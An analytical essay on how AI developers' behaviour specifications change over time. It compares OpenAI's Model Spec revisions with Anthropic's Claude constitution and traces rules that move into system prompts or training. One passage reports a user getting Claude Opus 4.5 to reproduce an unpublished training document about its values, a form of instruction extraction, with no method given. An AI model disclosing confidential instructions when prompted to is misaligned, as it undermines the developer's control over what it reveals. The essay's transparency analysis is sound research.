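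OpenAI has acted on this reasoning at least once. Its Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before giving the answer to a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training, and OpenAI has said that some of its rules existed only to make up for models' limited intelligence.

But better judgment can't replace every rule. OpenAI (2025, October version) says it writes out default behavior partly to make the model predictable. A business may prefer a model that always does the second-best thing to one that usually does the best thing. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide which content to refuse, and the public would have no detailed written rules to debate.

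I would expect this to protect rules about politics and danger better than rules about tone.

 The October 2026 revision fits that expectation.

### What OpenAI removed and added

The February 2025 Model Spec told the model not to end a reply with "Enjoy!" unless the user had said goodbye, and not to comment on a user's clothes when asked for a recipe. One example treated it as condescending to tell someone who calls Massachusetts a state that it is officially a commonwealth. Many of these rules came with sample conversations showing a good and a bad answer, so a small point of manners could take up half a page.

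The document also grew by a third in eight months, from about 180,000 characters in February 2025 to about 240,000 in October. It had about 28,000 words in mid-2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). At the same number of characters per word, the October version had about 37,000 words.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The model should now mostly adapt its style to each user's preferences, but it must still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side.

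OpenAI also added text. A new section on oversight requires the model to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Another new section, several pages long, covers how to use context such as past chats and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives some of its examples. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying when the bank details have changed. If a user once mentioned that she is pregnant, the model shouldn't reveal it in a draft to her colleagues.

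These additions suggest that new abilities create a need for new rules while making some old ones unnecessary. For example, a model needs a rule about revealing a secret it heard last month only if it can remember past conversations. The number of style rules clearly fell, but OpenAI's release note doesn't give the new version's length, so the document as a whole may not have shrunk.

Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The most serious prohibitions and the order in which instructions take priority stayed the same. He objected to OpenAI treating "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style. He also thought many of the new examples had obvious answers and so gave little help with hard cases. If he is right, some of the new text takes as much work to maintain as a useful rule but is less helpful.

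### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's 2023 constitution had 58 principles and about 1,200 words. One principle was to choose the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The Future of Life Institute criticized this approach for leaving the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long. That is very roughly 25,000 words, or 20 times the length of the 2023 version. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons. Most of the rest explains what Anthropic wants and why, so that Claude can work out what to do in cases the document doesn't list.

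Giving reasons didn't keep Claude's constitution short. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* observes that it is similar in size to the Model Spec, although the Model Spec is a collection of ranked rules and the constitution describes a character. Kaplow's distinction between when lawmakers settle a law's content and how much detail they include helps explain this. Anthropic leaves more decisions to the model, but still describes many considerations for it to weigh.

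A document made of reasons may need fewer additions later. If Claude understands why it should protect a user's privacy, Anthropic needn't add a rule for each new product that stores personal data. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether Claude broke a principle that involves weighing several things. Comparing the two documents will be useful once the companies have revised each several more times, provided that researchers also count the companies' other instructions.

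### Where deleted rules can go

A rule removed from a behavior document may still apply elsewhere. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, seven months before it next updated the Model Spec. On the day it retired the style rules, it also updated the version of GPT-6 that free users get to make its answers shorter and less flattering. OpenAI still makes decisions about style, but it has handed some of them to users, who can choose a tone and adjust things like warmth and emoji in a menu.

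Training can hide a rule more thoroughly than a system prompt can. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods to teach models the five values. If it rewards a model for answers that don't end with "Enjoy!", the model will behave as if the old rule were still there, but people outside the company will have no written rule to read. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that companies still disclosed little about their training data.

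Other rules were never public. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the first Model Spec drew on documentation that staff already used. Later versions mention "detailed policies", and the company says the public text leaves out some internal distinctions. Anthropic's constitution says the company may also give Claude more specific guidelines, such as where to draw the line on cybersecurity requests.

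Counting only public rules can also be misleading, as it is for Claude. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute could find only the 1,200-word constitution from 2023. Late that year a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a much longer document about its values, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The public versions therefore show a sudden jump in length in January 2026, although much of the growth had already happened in unpublished text.

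The same report found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers. These models also refuse some requests, so their developers must have decided what to refuse, whether or not they wrote those decisions down in one place.

A researcher could look for hidden rules by giving current models the sample conversations from OpenAI's retired style section and checking whether they still produce the answers that OpenAI used to call correct. A model that doesn't comment on someone's clothes would be weak evidence, because general politeness could explain it. But if a model still followed a more arbitrary rule, such as always putting code inside a code block, the rule would probably have survived in training or a system prompt.

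Developers could reduce the need for such detective work. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should describe how they get models to follow their specifications and report how well the models do so. The European Union's code of practice for AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. That report would still include a rule moved from the public specification into the system prompt, but it might omit a behavior that came only from training.
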